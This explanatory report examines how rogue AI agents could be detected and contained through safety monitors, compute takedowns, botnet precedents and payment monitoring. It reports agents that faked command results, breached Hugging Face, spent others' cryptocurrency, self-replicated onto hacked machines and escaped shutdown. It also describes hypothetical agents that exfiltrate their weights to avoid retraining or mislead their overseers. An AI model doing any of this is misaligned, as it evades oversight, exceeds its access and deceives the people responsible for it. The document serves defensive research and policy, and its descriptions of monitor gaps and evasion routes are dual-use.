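OpenAI has since tried to shorten the delay. Its software now scans agents' written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding any. The most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the people paged are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

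These targets add up to about an hour, in which an AI that doubles every 6 hours would grow by 12%. OpenAI estimates that the system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made that estimate after improving its monitoring on the same kinds of behaviour, so the system might be slower to recognise an unfamiliar attack.

People still decide whether to stop the agents, but OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if the staff it pages don't respond. Its eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Such procedures would prevent the kind of mistake the on-call staff made in June, but staff would also lose the chance to catch a false alarm.

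Even a small error rate produces many false alarms at this scale. If a company runs 50,000 agents and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, it will stop 50 harmless runs. In a test, this wastes some computing and an afternoon of a researcher's time. If the same monitor could shut down a model that hospitals or businesses rely on, one false alarm might do more damage than most of the misbehaviour the monitor was built to stop. A rogue AI could also set off false alarms on purpose to get staff to make the monitor less sensitive.

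As with circuit breakers, automatic action is easier to justify on a small scale. If a single run is paused and its state saved, a mistake is easy to reverse, and people could decide whether a wider shutdown is needed while the suspicious agent is paused.

The monitor can also miss an attack. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Anthropic's tests of the monitoring it used for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from earlier in 2026. Anthropic designed 40 simulated attacks and ran the monitor on them ten times. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten runs, and the monitor caught only eight every time. Newer monitors may do better, but a 30-minute rule has no effect on an attack that triggers no alert.

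Some of the agents in July also tampered with their own records. In at least 96 transcripts, agents faked results using a technique that made them appear to run one command while they ran another. All the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, and the agents made little effort to disguise their written reasoning. That is encouraging for monitoring that relies on reading this reasoning, as long as future models continue to reason openly.

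### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

A government would probably take longer to decide than a company. In an exercise called Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues asked people to play the US president's senior national security advisers during an attack by rogue AI. They ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and RAND published the results that October. Each two-hour run had 11 to 14 players. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the others were analysts.

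The exercise had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack hit vehicles, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. By then the agents had spread around the world and were taking control of factories. The players did not know what the agents wanted and could not communicate with them.

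In every run, how the players wanted to respond depended on who they thought was responsible. If they blamed China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, so they delayed choosing because they were unsure who the attacker was.

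They did identify some measures that made sense in either case, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. In the second turn they also wanted to attack the AI, and discussed options ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic weapons.

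The players doubted that the government could carry out much of this. They did not know which connected machines were in use across the country, or which infrastructure to unplug first. They would have needed information and help with shutdowns from the companies that owned the systems, but had no established way to coordinate with them at short notice. They also lacked a response plan, rules for engaging an autonomous AI, and communications they could trust if the AI had compromised ordinary networks.

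Smith and colleagues invited people from the Treasury, but the options they report do not include blocking payments. They mention finance only as infrastructure that would need a backup. The scenario may partly explain this, since an AI that has already seized factories has little need to buy server time. The report also summarises common themes, so a player may have suggested freezing accounts and the report left it out.

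A two-hour game can't show whether any of these measures would work. It also didn't measure how long a real government would take to identify the attacker, because the researchers wrote the week's delay into the scenario. But if that delay is realistic, it would be disastrous against a fast-growing AI. An AI that doubled its number of copies every 6 hours would double 28 times in a week, enough for one copy to become more than 250 million if the hardware existed.

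Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The bill would let federal officials require AI companies to disable models that the officials judge capable of catastrophic harm. It could speed up a decision to shut down copies on a company's own machines, but an order to the developer would not stop copies running elsewhere.

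### Why payment records gain value over months

If an AI doubles every 60 days, bank reports and court orders are fast enough once somebody suspects it, so the main delay is detection. The AI grows about 68-fold if nobody notices it for a year, which matters far more than taking 30 days to file a report.

The evidence also gets stronger over time. One payment for a server reveals almost nothing, but six months of payments to four cloud companies, from a firm with no staff or customers, would look much stranger. Real-time monitoring has to detect a pattern from its first few transactions, whereas an investigator looking back can see all of it.

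Financial records usually last long enough to make this possible. US banks must keep many transaction records for five years, and entries on a public blockchain are effectively permanent. Technical records may disappear sooner. Amazon's cloud service, for instance, keeps its history of account activity for only 90 days unless the customer arranges to store it for longer. If an AI opened its first account a year ago, the payment record may be the best surviving evidence.

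Payments can also connect accounts at companies that don't share information about their customers. Suppose one provider discovers a rogue AI and gives investigators the card number on the account. The bank that issued the card can list every other company paid with it. Each of those companies can then identify the accounts the card was used for and any other cards or wallets used to pay for them. This could lead investigators to copies of the AI that no other provider had noticed.

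Section 314(a) of the USA Patriot Act already lets FinCEN send a suspect's name to thousands of financial institutions. They normally have two weeks to check for accounts from the past 12 months and transactions from the past six months. An AI with a 60-day doubling time would grow by less than a fifth in those two weeks.

This power covers only investigations of terrorism and money laundering, so investigators might not be able to use it against an AI that earned its money lawfully. They also need the name of a sponsor, a company or the person whose identity the AI used. A rogue AI that paid for each account from a separate source would leave fewer connections, and one running on hijacked compute might leave none.

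Investigators can later search a developer's logs as well as payment records. An OpenAI model spent somebody else's test cryptocurrency in June 2026, and an audit of the model's logs revealed it three months later. A developer that keeps complete logs may learn more from them than from a bank. Payment records are more useful once an AI has left the developer and the record of its activity is split among companies that each hold a small part.

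### An escaped agent and an authorised one

Bollinger and colleagues describe two threat models, and payment records are much more useful against one of them. The first is a "power-seeking agent" that escapes its developer and accumulates resources. In their hypothetical example, an agent in a laboratory's research system learns that an upcoming evaluation may lead to its modification or shutdown. Over several weeks, it requests extra computing power under plausible pretexts and uses stolen credentials to copy its weights to outside cloud servers. It later pays for more servers with cryptocurrency it earned by finding software flaws and claiming the rewards.

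Bollinger and colleagues suggest looking for billing anomalies and for cryptocurrency wallets that behave unlike a person's. In the example, however, the agent starts paying only after several copies are running outside the laboratory. It uses the laboratory's computers in the first stage and stolen credentials in the second. Staff who noticed the unusual computing requests could stop the agent before it had spent anything.

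Payment records would still help defenders find the outside copies. They might also help establish where the agent came from, which gets harder as it moves to its own infrastructure. Defenders could trace an early payment to the stolen account, and from there to the laboratory.

Bollinger and colleagues warn that an AI might acquire resources in hours, whereas human attackers usually take weeks or months. It could also prepare quietly for weeks and then expand all at once. Payment records from the quiet period would be useful only if investigators examined them before the expansion, or if the AI still depended on the same accounts afterwards.

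The second threat model is institutional compromise by a lawfully deployed agent. In the example, a defence ministry lets an AI manage its military supplies. The system has access to inventories, transport, procurement and budgets, and it pursues efficiency so aggressively that its decisions depart from what commanders intended. It gives convincing explanations when people question it. Over six months the ministry comes to depend on the system's choices, and it discovers only in combat that forward units lack supplies.

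This agent needs no outside account and makes no payments of its own. The ministry pays real suppliers for real goods, and its bank would see normal activity from an established customer. Investigators looking for unexplained purchases of computing would find none, however far back they searched.

The ministry's spending could still expose the problem. Bollinger and colleagues recommend looking for purchases that become concentrated among fewer suppliers, budgets that diverge from the stated strategy, and contract changes that gradually give the system more to do. Outsiders can sometimes get this information from procurement databases or freedom-of-information requests. But a careless manager or a change of policy could produce the same patterns, so somebody has to compare the spending with the commanders' orders.

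That is work for an auditor inside the ministry, since a bank doesn't know what the orders were. It also gets harder as the system proves useful, because people check its decisions less carefully. If the auditor finds a problem, freezing the ministry's payments would leave the troops even shorter of supplies. The ministry would instead have to withdraw the system's access and have people place the orders, which it can do quickly only if it has kept enough staff who know how.

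Some cases could combine the two models. For example, an authorised agent might rent servers outside the institution and charge them to the institution's account. The bank would probably see an ordinary business expense, but an accounts department that checks each new supplier could ask who ordered the servers.

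## A few copies and many

A rogue AI's doubling time depends on how fast new copies appear and how fast defenders stop the existing ones. Qu and colleagues use these two rates to define their Level 3, at which an agent survives as a family of copies even though defenders can shut down any single one. The family persists when

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

λ_spawn is the rate at which new copies start running, and λ_takedown is the rate at which defenders stop them. As an illustration, suppose each copy produces an average of 0.10 new copies a day, and defenders stop 8% of all copies each day. The population then grows by about 2% a day and doubles in about 35 days. An average copy lasts 12.5 days and produces 1.25 new ones in that time.

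New copies can run on machines that the AI pays for or on hijacked machines, and blocking payments prevents only the paid ones.

| Situation | New copies per copy per day | Takedowns per copy per day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments go through | 0.10 | 0.08 | Doubles in about 35 days |
| Payments blocked, half of new copies were paid for | 0.05 | 0.08 | Halves in about 23 days |
| Payments blocked, nine tenths of new copies were on hijacked machines | 0.09 | 0.08 | Doubles in about 69 days |

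At these rates, blocking all of the AI's payments shrinks the population only if the AI was paying for more than a fifth of its new copies. The calculation assumes the AI doesn't hijack more machines when it can't pay. It also leaves out the copies already running on rented machines, which stop when the rental period ends. If those are a tenth of all copies, the AI would replace them in less than two weeks.

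Both rates are averages, and luck matters a lot when there are few copies. If each copy multiplies and fails independently, the chance that a population starting with n copies eventually dies out is (0.08/0.10)^n, or 0.8^n. That is 80% for one copy, 11% for ten and about 0.1% for thirty. A single escaped copy would therefore probably die out, even though copies multiply faster than they fail on average. Ten copies on one account are hardly more likely to survive than one, because the provider can stop them all by closing the account.

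A constant takedown rate of 8% is also optimistic for a large population. To maintain it, defenders have to stop less than one copy a day when there are 10 copies, but 800 a day when there are 10,000. Preventing growth at that size takes 1,000 a day. If every takedown requires an email to a hosting company and the defenders can manage 100 a day, they can shrink a population of fewer than 1,000 copies, but a larger one will keep growing.

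*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar threshold for unsafe behaviour that spreads between agents. An agent that would rarely invent a forbidden shortcut may adopt one that another agent presents as established practice. Control fails when such behaviour spreads faster than agents correct themselves or people contain it. Defenders may then be able to stop the spread by isolating the agents from one another, without shutting any down.

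### How readily models copy themselves

The research group Palisade measured the copying step in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May 2026. The researchers gave an AI agent access to one machine and told it to break into a second, deliberately vulnerable machine and install a model there, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

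| Model controlling the agent | Model it installed | Successful runs, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% |

Qwen is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and anyone can download the weights of the Qwen models in the table. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their weights private, so the Claude and GPT models installed a Qwen model instead of themselves.

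The percentages exclude refusals, and Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, usually because it recognised the task as unauthorised access. They therefore measure ability, and an unmodified model would copy itself less often than they suggest. However, anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada with one instruction. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and Palisade puts the time for each copy at 30 to 60 minutes.

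A population would grow much more slowly than that, because most attempts fail. In repeated tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 9% for the second link in the chain and 6% for the third. At a 9% success rate, a copy needs about 11 attempts on average to produce one new copy.

The conditions were also easy. Each target had a single planted weakness and none of the defences that companies normally use, and the AI was told which machine to attack. Outside the test, it would first have to find vulnerable machines with powerful enough chips. Palisade thinks this would probably be the main bottleneck, since few servers on the public internet have such chips. More recent models would probably be better at breaking in and installing the software, but they would face the same shortage of suitable machines.

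Defenders can look for signs of a new copy, including a very large file transfer, heavy chip use and a model server that nobody on the staff installed. But companies that work with AI produce the same signs every day. Palisade cites a median of 10 days for businesses to detect an intrusion. If detection happened at a constant rate, that median would mean finding about 7% of copies a day, close to the 8% in the illustration above.

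### Copying to avoid shutdown

Palisade's agents copied themselves because the researchers told them to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested what agents did when something kept shutting them down. The team ran each agent as a service on a cluster of machines and told it to keep that service available. An automatic process then kept reducing the number of running instances. To succeed, the agent had to set up a separate service that the process didn't control.

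Of the 21 model variants, 18 started extra instances in at least some runs, but only seven completed the escape. Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped most often, in 70% of its runs. Qwen-2.5-72B started new instances in 80% of its runs but never escaped, because it kept adding them to the service that was being shrunk. Some models also started far more instances than the task required. Claude Sonnet 4 started more than three in 90% of its runs.

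These results are weak evidence that AI systems want to survive. The instruction made staying available the agent's job, and the agent already had permission to start services on the cluster. The models were also old by the time the report appeared in February 2026, and current ones would probably escape more often. The failures do illustrate that extra copies give little protection if one action can remove them all.

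### What the copies cost

Qwen3.5-122B runs on two Nvidia H100 AI chips. Palisade puts the rental price of the pair at $5 to $8 an hour, so running one copy continuously for a year would cost about $44,000 to $70,000. Each of the two smaller Qwen3.6 models runs on one older chip at $1 to $2 an hour, or about $9,000 to $18,000 a year.

The payments for a few copies are small enough to hide among ordinary ones. Even ten copies of the larger model would cost less than $60,000 a month, an amount many software companies spend on servers.

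Ten thousand copies would cost about $440 million to $700 million a year and occupy 20,000 chips. An AI that rented them from a few providers would be a major customer of each. It could instead open 10,000 small accounts, but it would need thousands of identities and payment methods, and any that it reused would link the accounts. It would also have to earn hundreds of millions of dollars to break even, and the platforms and customers paying it would have records too.

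Many copies of an AI running on paid compute are much easier to find through payments than a few. But they may be found late, because an AI that can afford 10,000 copies has already been operating successfully for some time.

Renting ten thousand pairs of H100 chips would cost more than $1 million a day. If the AI hijacked them, it would pay nothing, and thousands of victims would share the cost. Nobody could tell how many copies were running until someone connected the victims' complaints.

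### Large models and small ones

A model's size determines which machines can run it. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, roughly one byte per parameter. The largest open model that Liu and colleagues list, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters. At the same ratio, its weights would need about 1,000 gigabytes, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. Each copy would require at least 13 chips, which in practice means two eight-chip servers with a fast connection between them. Stronger compression could halve the memory needed, but it usually lowers the model's quality.

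Sixteen H100 chips at Palisade's prices cost $40 to $64 an hour, or about $350,000 to $560,000 a year. Ten thousand copies, at sixteen chips each, would need 160,000 chips. Few sites have close to that many, and their operators can cut the power. Developers don't publish the sizes of the best closed models, but those models probably also need specialised servers.

Small models can run on many more computers. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B are both below the limit of about 40 billion parameters that the research group Epoch AI uses for models that fit on a top gaming graphics card. If such a model spread to home computers, there would often be no compute provider to contact.

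Small models are also improving quickly. Qwen3.5-35B never completed a copy in Palisade's test, but its successor, which has the same number of parameters, did so in 13% of runs. So the number of machines that could host a capable copy is growing even if nobody buys new hardware.

A large rogue AI could also use small models as helpers, much as Claude Opus 4.6 installed a Qwen model in the test. Defenders might then face a few highly capable copies in data centres and many weaker ones elsewhere. Shutting down the capable copies would remove most of the planning ability, even if clearing the weaker ones took months.

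### Cutting what the copies share

Removing copies one at a time takes effort in proportion to their number. If they all rely on the same thing, defenders may be able to stop them with a single action.

| What the copies share | Who can cut it | What happens to the copies | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| An account or cluster | The compute provider | They stop at once | Copies run elsewhere |
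| A hosted model | The company selling access | They can no longer reason or act | Copies hold their own weights, or switch to another seller |
| A wallet | A stablecoin issuer, an exchange or anyone else with the key | Paid copies stop when their rental runs out | Copies use hijacked machines or have their own money |
| A control server | Its hosting company, domain registrar or network operator | They lose their instructions and contact with one another | Copies can continue on their own |

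The hosted model is the best of these targets, because closing one account can stop an agent no matter how many machines run its software. The full copies that Palisade tested don't depend on a hosted model. Each carries its own weights and, once installed, needs only a machine and electricity. The Palisade researchers conclude that a population of such copies would have no single off switch.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. They write that no party can enforce a shutdown across a self-copying population once it is loose on the open internet. They recommend that organisations limit in advance how many agents can run, how much computing they can use and how much they can spend in total. These limits can stop a population while it is still small and inside one organisation.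 They also help with a less dramatic problem the report describes, in which agents that an organisation believes it has switched off keep running unsupervised.

If an AI's copies shared nothing, their separate wallets would keep them from pooling savings to buy a large amount of compute, and they would find it harder to divide up work without a common server. A population built to survive takedowns may therefore be less dangerous while it lasts, unless the copies find a way to coordinate that defenders can't interrupt.

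### What happens after a botnet takedown

The closest precedent for a scattered population of hijacked copies is a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that criminals control remotely. Authorities usually attack the infrastructure the devices share. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that in March 2026, the United States, Canada and Germany dismantled the online infrastructure behind four botnets that had compromised more than three million routers, cameras and other devices. Investigators seized internet domains and virtual servers without having to visit the devices.

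However, operators can replace control servers. FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* (2026) reports that the network company Lumen blocked traffic to more than 550 servers controlling two of those botnets over the four months to January, an average of four or five a day.

The largest attacks did become less common. Cloudflare (2026), which protects websites against floods of traffic, counted 251 attacks above one terabit per second in the third quarter of 2026, down from 805 in the second. The company links the drop to the takedown. But the second quarter also came after the takedown, so something else may have contributed. Smaller attacks increased, and the total number of attacks was about three times that of a year earlier.

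Other criminal networks have recovered within weeks or months. The operators of Lumma, a program that steals passwords and other data, began rebuilding its infrastructure within weeks of a takedown in May 2025, and Trend Micro found that attacks had returned to their usual level over June and July. The Qakbot botnet was active again about three months after its takedown, according to ITPro's *History tells us ALPHV will likely recover from recent takedown*. *Marked for Disruption* (2021), which reviews earlier research, warns that an incomplete takedown may lead operators to make their network more resilient.

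The most detailed measurements are of DDoS-for-hire services, websites that customers pay to flood a target with traffic. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) followed two rounds of seizures by police in several countries.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Services seized | 48 | 11, nine of them for the second time |
| Services that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
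| Median time to get a newly registered address working | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | Down 20–40% for about six weeks | No clear effect |

The returning services' new sites drew 80–90% fewer visits than their old ones had before the first seizures. The number of attacks recovered anyway, apparently because new small services opened and the two largest had survived both rounds of seizures. Even the six-week drop may be partly seasonal, since attacks often decline around Christmas.

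Repeating the takedowns worked less well than one might expect. The operators who were easiest to discourage left after the first round, and those who remained had learned to replace a lost address quickly. In terms of Qu and colleagues' condition, the police raised the takedown rate for a day and then let it fall, while the rate of new services stayed high.

The study also found that many small services resold attacks they bought automatically from larger ones, a dependence that the number of websites did not show. Ten suppliers received 97% of the automated orders that reached the seized sites. Many seemingly separate AI agents in a swarm could likewise rely on a few companies for their models, and defenders who counted only the agents would overlook this.

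Payments were another shared dependency. *Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, analyses leaked records from vDOS, a DDoS-for-hire service that earned more than $597,000 in two years. Researchers had posed as customers to identify the PayPal accounts of several such services, and PayPal then seized the accounts. PYMNTS reports that monthly revenue at vDOS fell from more than $42,000 to just over $20,000. In a separate analysis, Pandey and colleagues found that customers who had used regulated payments were unlikely to switch to bitcoin. The loss of income weakened vDOS, but the service kept running until authorities arrested the people behind it.

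### Where the comparison with AI fails

Pressure on the people who run a criminal network can work when seizing its servers doesn't. In May 2026, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man accused of building and running Kimwolf, one of the four botnets, according to KrebsOnSecurity. Lumma's activity dropped markedly after somebody published the identities of its alleged core members, though Trend Micro saw it rising again from late October 2025. Some DDoS-for-hire operators told their customers that the business had become too risky. A rogue AI without a sponsor has nobody to arrest or frighten, so it may recover from a takedown faster than these criminal networks did.

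A hijacked router also needs instructions. When defenders cut off the control server, the router stays infected but does nothing new until somebody regains control of it. A full copy of an AI can look for new machines by itself and could rebuild the control server. It could also work at night and wouldn't have to learn of the seizure from the news, so it might respond faster than the 19 hours that a typical DDoS-for-hire operator took.

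Hardware requirements help the defenders. A botnet can use almost any connected device, even a cheap television box, but an AI needs machines with expensive chips, because a television box can't run a 27-billion-parameter model. The owners of such machines have more reason to look after them. Securing these machines would lower λ_spawn directly and also help against human criminals.

DDoS-for-hire services also depend on customers being able to find them, which is why they lost so many visitors when they moved to new web addresses. A rogue AI has the same weakness only if it sells its work under a known name.

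Defenders also have to be more thorough than police are with a botnet, because a few surviving copies of an AI can start the population again, while a few infected routers are harmless once their operator is in prison. At the rates in the illustration, a population cut to one copy would die out four times in five, but a population cut to five would have about a two-in-three chance of growing back.

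## What payment monitoring adds and what it costs lawful agents

Compute providers will stop some rogue AIs without any help from a bank. Payment monitoring should therefore get credit only for what providers miss, and its added value, as a share of all rogue activity, is

(1 − c) × s × m

Here c is the share of rogue activity that providers catch, s is the share of the remainder that runs on paid rather than hijacked compute, and m is the share of those payments that monitoring catches.

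Suppose providers catch 80% of rogue activity, half of what they miss runs on paid compute, and payment monitoring catches 30% of the payments for that compute. Monitoring then raises the share of rogue activity caught by 3 percentage points (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3). If providers catch only 30%, and 90% of what they miss runs on paid compute, the same monitoring adds about 19 points (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.3).

Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the figures are only illustrations, but they help in deciding where to put the effort. In the first case, providers could match the effect of the entire payment scheme by raising their own catch rate from 80% to 83%. In the second, they would have to raise it from 30% to 49%, which could be difficult if many of them are abroad or unwilling to look.

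The quantities also affect one another. An AI that expects banks to watch its payments has a reason to hijack machines instead. If that lowered s from 0.9 to 0.5 in the second case, monitoring would add 10.5 points instead of 19. However, the formula omits monitoring's value in tracing further copies after a provider has found the first one.

### What agents buy in late 2026

The number of rogue AI payments that monitoring catches depends on whether they look different from those in agent commerce, in which AI agents lawfully buy, sell and pay on behalf of people or firms. Several protocols now support agent commerce.

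| Protocol | Launched by | How the agent pays | What the seller learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| x402 | Coinbase, May 2025 | From its own wallet, usually in a stablecoin | A wallet address |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe, September 2025 | With a payment token limited to one seller and a maximum amount | The buyer's order and delivery details |
| Agent Payments Protocol | Google, September 2025 | Under a mandate that the user has digitally signed | Proof of what the user authorised |
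| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa, October 2025 | By card, with a signature on the agent's request | That Visa recognises the agent |

The x402 protocol needs the least human involvement. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) explains that the protocol revives a web status code, "402 Payment Required", which engineers reserved in 1997 and hardly anybody used. When an agent requests something that costs money, the server replies with this code, a price, a payment address and the tokens it accepts. The agent's wallet signs the payment, the blockchain settles it and the server grants access. The agent needs no account or access key, and no person has to approve the purchase.

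By September 2026, agents had made more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain run by Coinbase, according to the analytics firm Chainalysis. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, adds that spending is getting faster and users keep refilling their agents' wallets, which suggests that developers have made such payments part of everyday work. Including other blockchains, FintecDaily puts the total at more than 165 million payments, worth over $50 million. The average payment was about 30 cents, but 87% were for 10 cents or less, so the other 13% must account for most of the money.

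A cumulative total can't fall, however, so it may hide a decline. Adams (2026), in *Is there an agentic payments bubble?*, reports that volume on x402 fell 93% during 2026 and suggests that the technology is ahead of demand. The current volume is also uncertain. x402intel (2026), in *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?*, could tie only $32,900 of payments on Base to known sellers over 30 days, while a third party's count for the same protocol was about $1.24 million. The lower figure omits payments that the site couldn't match to a seller, and the site didn't verify the higher figure. Both are tiny compared with people's card spending.

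Answers from AI models are the largest category of purchase by agents, so buying compute is normal for a lawful agent and is weak evidence that an AI is rogue. At 2 cents an answer, an agent spending $75 a day would make 3,750 payments, each too small to attract attention.

Timing is no better as a sign. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, from a small data site, attributes 87% of the agent payments it covers to 446 addresses that never stop. Nearly half of the 39,843 addresses that have ever paid did so only once. It is therefore normal for a wallet to pay through the night or to be abandoned after one purchase. ASPERN could link only 584 of the paying addresses, about 1.5%, to an agent it could name.

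### The false-alarm problem

Rogue AIs would be rare among lawful agents, so even an accurate test would produce mostly false alarms. The table shows the results of applying the same test to two groups. The test catches 90% of rogue AIs and wrongly flags 1% of lawful accounts.

| | All agent accounts | Large buyers of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 10 million | 20,000 |
| Rogue AIs among them | 100 | 60 |
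| True alarms | 90 | 54 |
| False alarms | About 100,000 | About 200 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | About 1 in 1,100 | About 1 in 5 |

If checking an alarm takes an hour, the first list would keep more than 50 people busy for a year, while one person could work through the second in about six weeks. For one alarm in five to be real when the test covers all agent accounts, it could wrongly flag only about one lawful account in 30,000, instead of one in 100.

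The narrower check finds fewer rogue AIs. If the 60 rogue AIs are part of the same 100, checking only large buyers misses the other 40, and investigators find 54 instead of 90. Those 40 buy less compute, so they are probably less dangerous for now, but one of them might be a highly capable AI that has only just escaped.

Repeating the test makes broad monitoring worse. If a bank ran it every month and its errors were independent, it would flag about 11% of lawful accounts at least once a year, or 1.1 million of the 10 million. In practice, the test would probably flag the same unusual customers repeatedly, which would affect fewer people but be harder on each of them.

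A second test helps if it uses different evidence. Suppose investigators run another test, with the same error rates, on every agent the first one flagged. If the errors are independent, the second test will still flag 81 of the 90 rogue AIs and cut the false alarms from 100,000 to about 1,000. But if both tests use payment data, a lawful agent that triggers the first will probably trigger the second. A compute provider's records of what its machines are doing would be a much better second test than more financial data.

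Banks' existing monitoring gives an idea of what to expect. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large US banks, published *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 institutions. These institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious-activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports. These figures suggest that roughly one alert in 600 led to a response the bank knew about.

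That figure is only a rough guide to the false-alarm rate, because several alerts can lead to one report, and investigators may use a report without telling the bank. The trade group also wants lighter rules. Still, these banks were looking for crimes they had known for decades and had past cases to learn from, while monitoring for rogue AI would start with almost no past cases.

Most of those alerts didn't harm the customer, because a bank employee closed them. Customers are harmed when a bank decides they aren't worth the trouble and closes their accounts. In February 2024 the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee published figures showing that eight banks had closed more than 140,000 small-business accounts in a year, or 2.7% of the total. The reasons ranged from dormant accounts to suspected crime, and the figures don't show how many closures were mistakes.

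Suspicious-activity reports are secret, so a customer who loses an account this way may never learn why or get the chance to correct a misunderstanding about what an agent was doing. The closure also stops everything else that depended on the account. A developer with one experimental agent could have wages and rent payments interrupted.

### Know-your-agent pilots

Fraud systems already treat signs of automation as a warning. Lev Brodsky of the payments company FinteqHub gives the example of a purchase at 3 a.m. from a cloud server, with no sign of a person browsing the shop (Daly, 2026, *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*). Such a purchase would be suspicious for a human customer but routine for an agent. Know-your-agent checks try to separate the two cases by establishing which agent is paying, for whom, and with what authority.

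Visa is running a live pilot with two companies that handle business invoices, BILL and Billtrust. When an agent starts a payment, Billtrust authenticates the agent using Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, and the agent then has BILL complete the payment.

J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, Kinexys, has finished the first phase of a more complicated test with Hyundai Card, a South Korean card company. A Hyundai Card agent managed euros in a Frankfurt account and could request currency trades. Hyundai Card had digitally signed a mandate setting out what its agent was allowed to do. A Kinexys agent checked each request against the mandate, then made the trade, refused it or passed it to a person.

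In both pilots, established companies had agreed in advance to deal with each other. Most shops and compute providers would have to recognise agents that belong to strangers, which is harder. Daly also judges that the pilots are far from letting agents choose suppliers and negotiate terms independently.

Ant International, a payments company from the Chinese group Ant, began work with Mastercard and Visa in September on a shared framework that would let card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces recognise one another's trusted agents. *'Know your agent'* (Gordon, 2026) reports that they will work through an industry platform convened by Singapore's central bank. The framework could help with containment if the companies share cancellations as well as approvals. A developer that lost control of an agent could then cancel its credentials across the whole framework at once.

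Recognising an agent doesn't guarantee how it will behave. Gordon cites an April note from the International Monetary Fund observing that an AI agent may respond differently to the same prompt, whereas payment systems depend on predictable rules. An agent could pass every check one day and exceed its authority the next with the same valid credentials. Mandates partly address this problem by limiting what each payment can be for, whatever the agent decides to do.

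### What regulators plan

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has gone furthest in public, with its Mills Review of AI in finance. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the review sets out six things agents need to work properly. They include identity, which UK rules do not yet define for an agent, and data, including what the agent is trying to achieve, for whom and why. A truthful record of an agent's goals would help anyone investigating a rogue AI, but it would also contain sensitive information about the owner's plans.

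In October the FCA announced a framework for agentic finance that would cover agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The following month, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms.

Albu (2026) summarises the FCA's expectations in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*. Regulated firms remain responsible for the agents they use, including those built by other companies. They should also work out how to tell when a customer's agent is contacting them, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. The FCA asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent or made from a wallet that an agent controls. It also plans a "policy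 sprint" with firms, technology providers and policymakers.

A cautious bank might refuse payments from all AI agents, including lawful ones, which would avoid liability without requiring the bank to identify rogue AIs. The FCA says it wants agents to have clear limits that protect consumers, and it has described good and poor practice for firms (O’Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*). Such limits are more promising than a blanket refusal because they could help banks tell lawful agents from rogue ones.

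Liability for agents' purchases is still unsettled. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives the example of a user who lets an agent spend £100 a month. The user hasn't approved any particular purchase, so it is unclear which purchases count as unauthorised, and whether the user, the developer, the payment company or the shop should bear a loss. The FCA and the Treasury are considering whether payment rules need to change for agents, according to Linklaters' *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins*.

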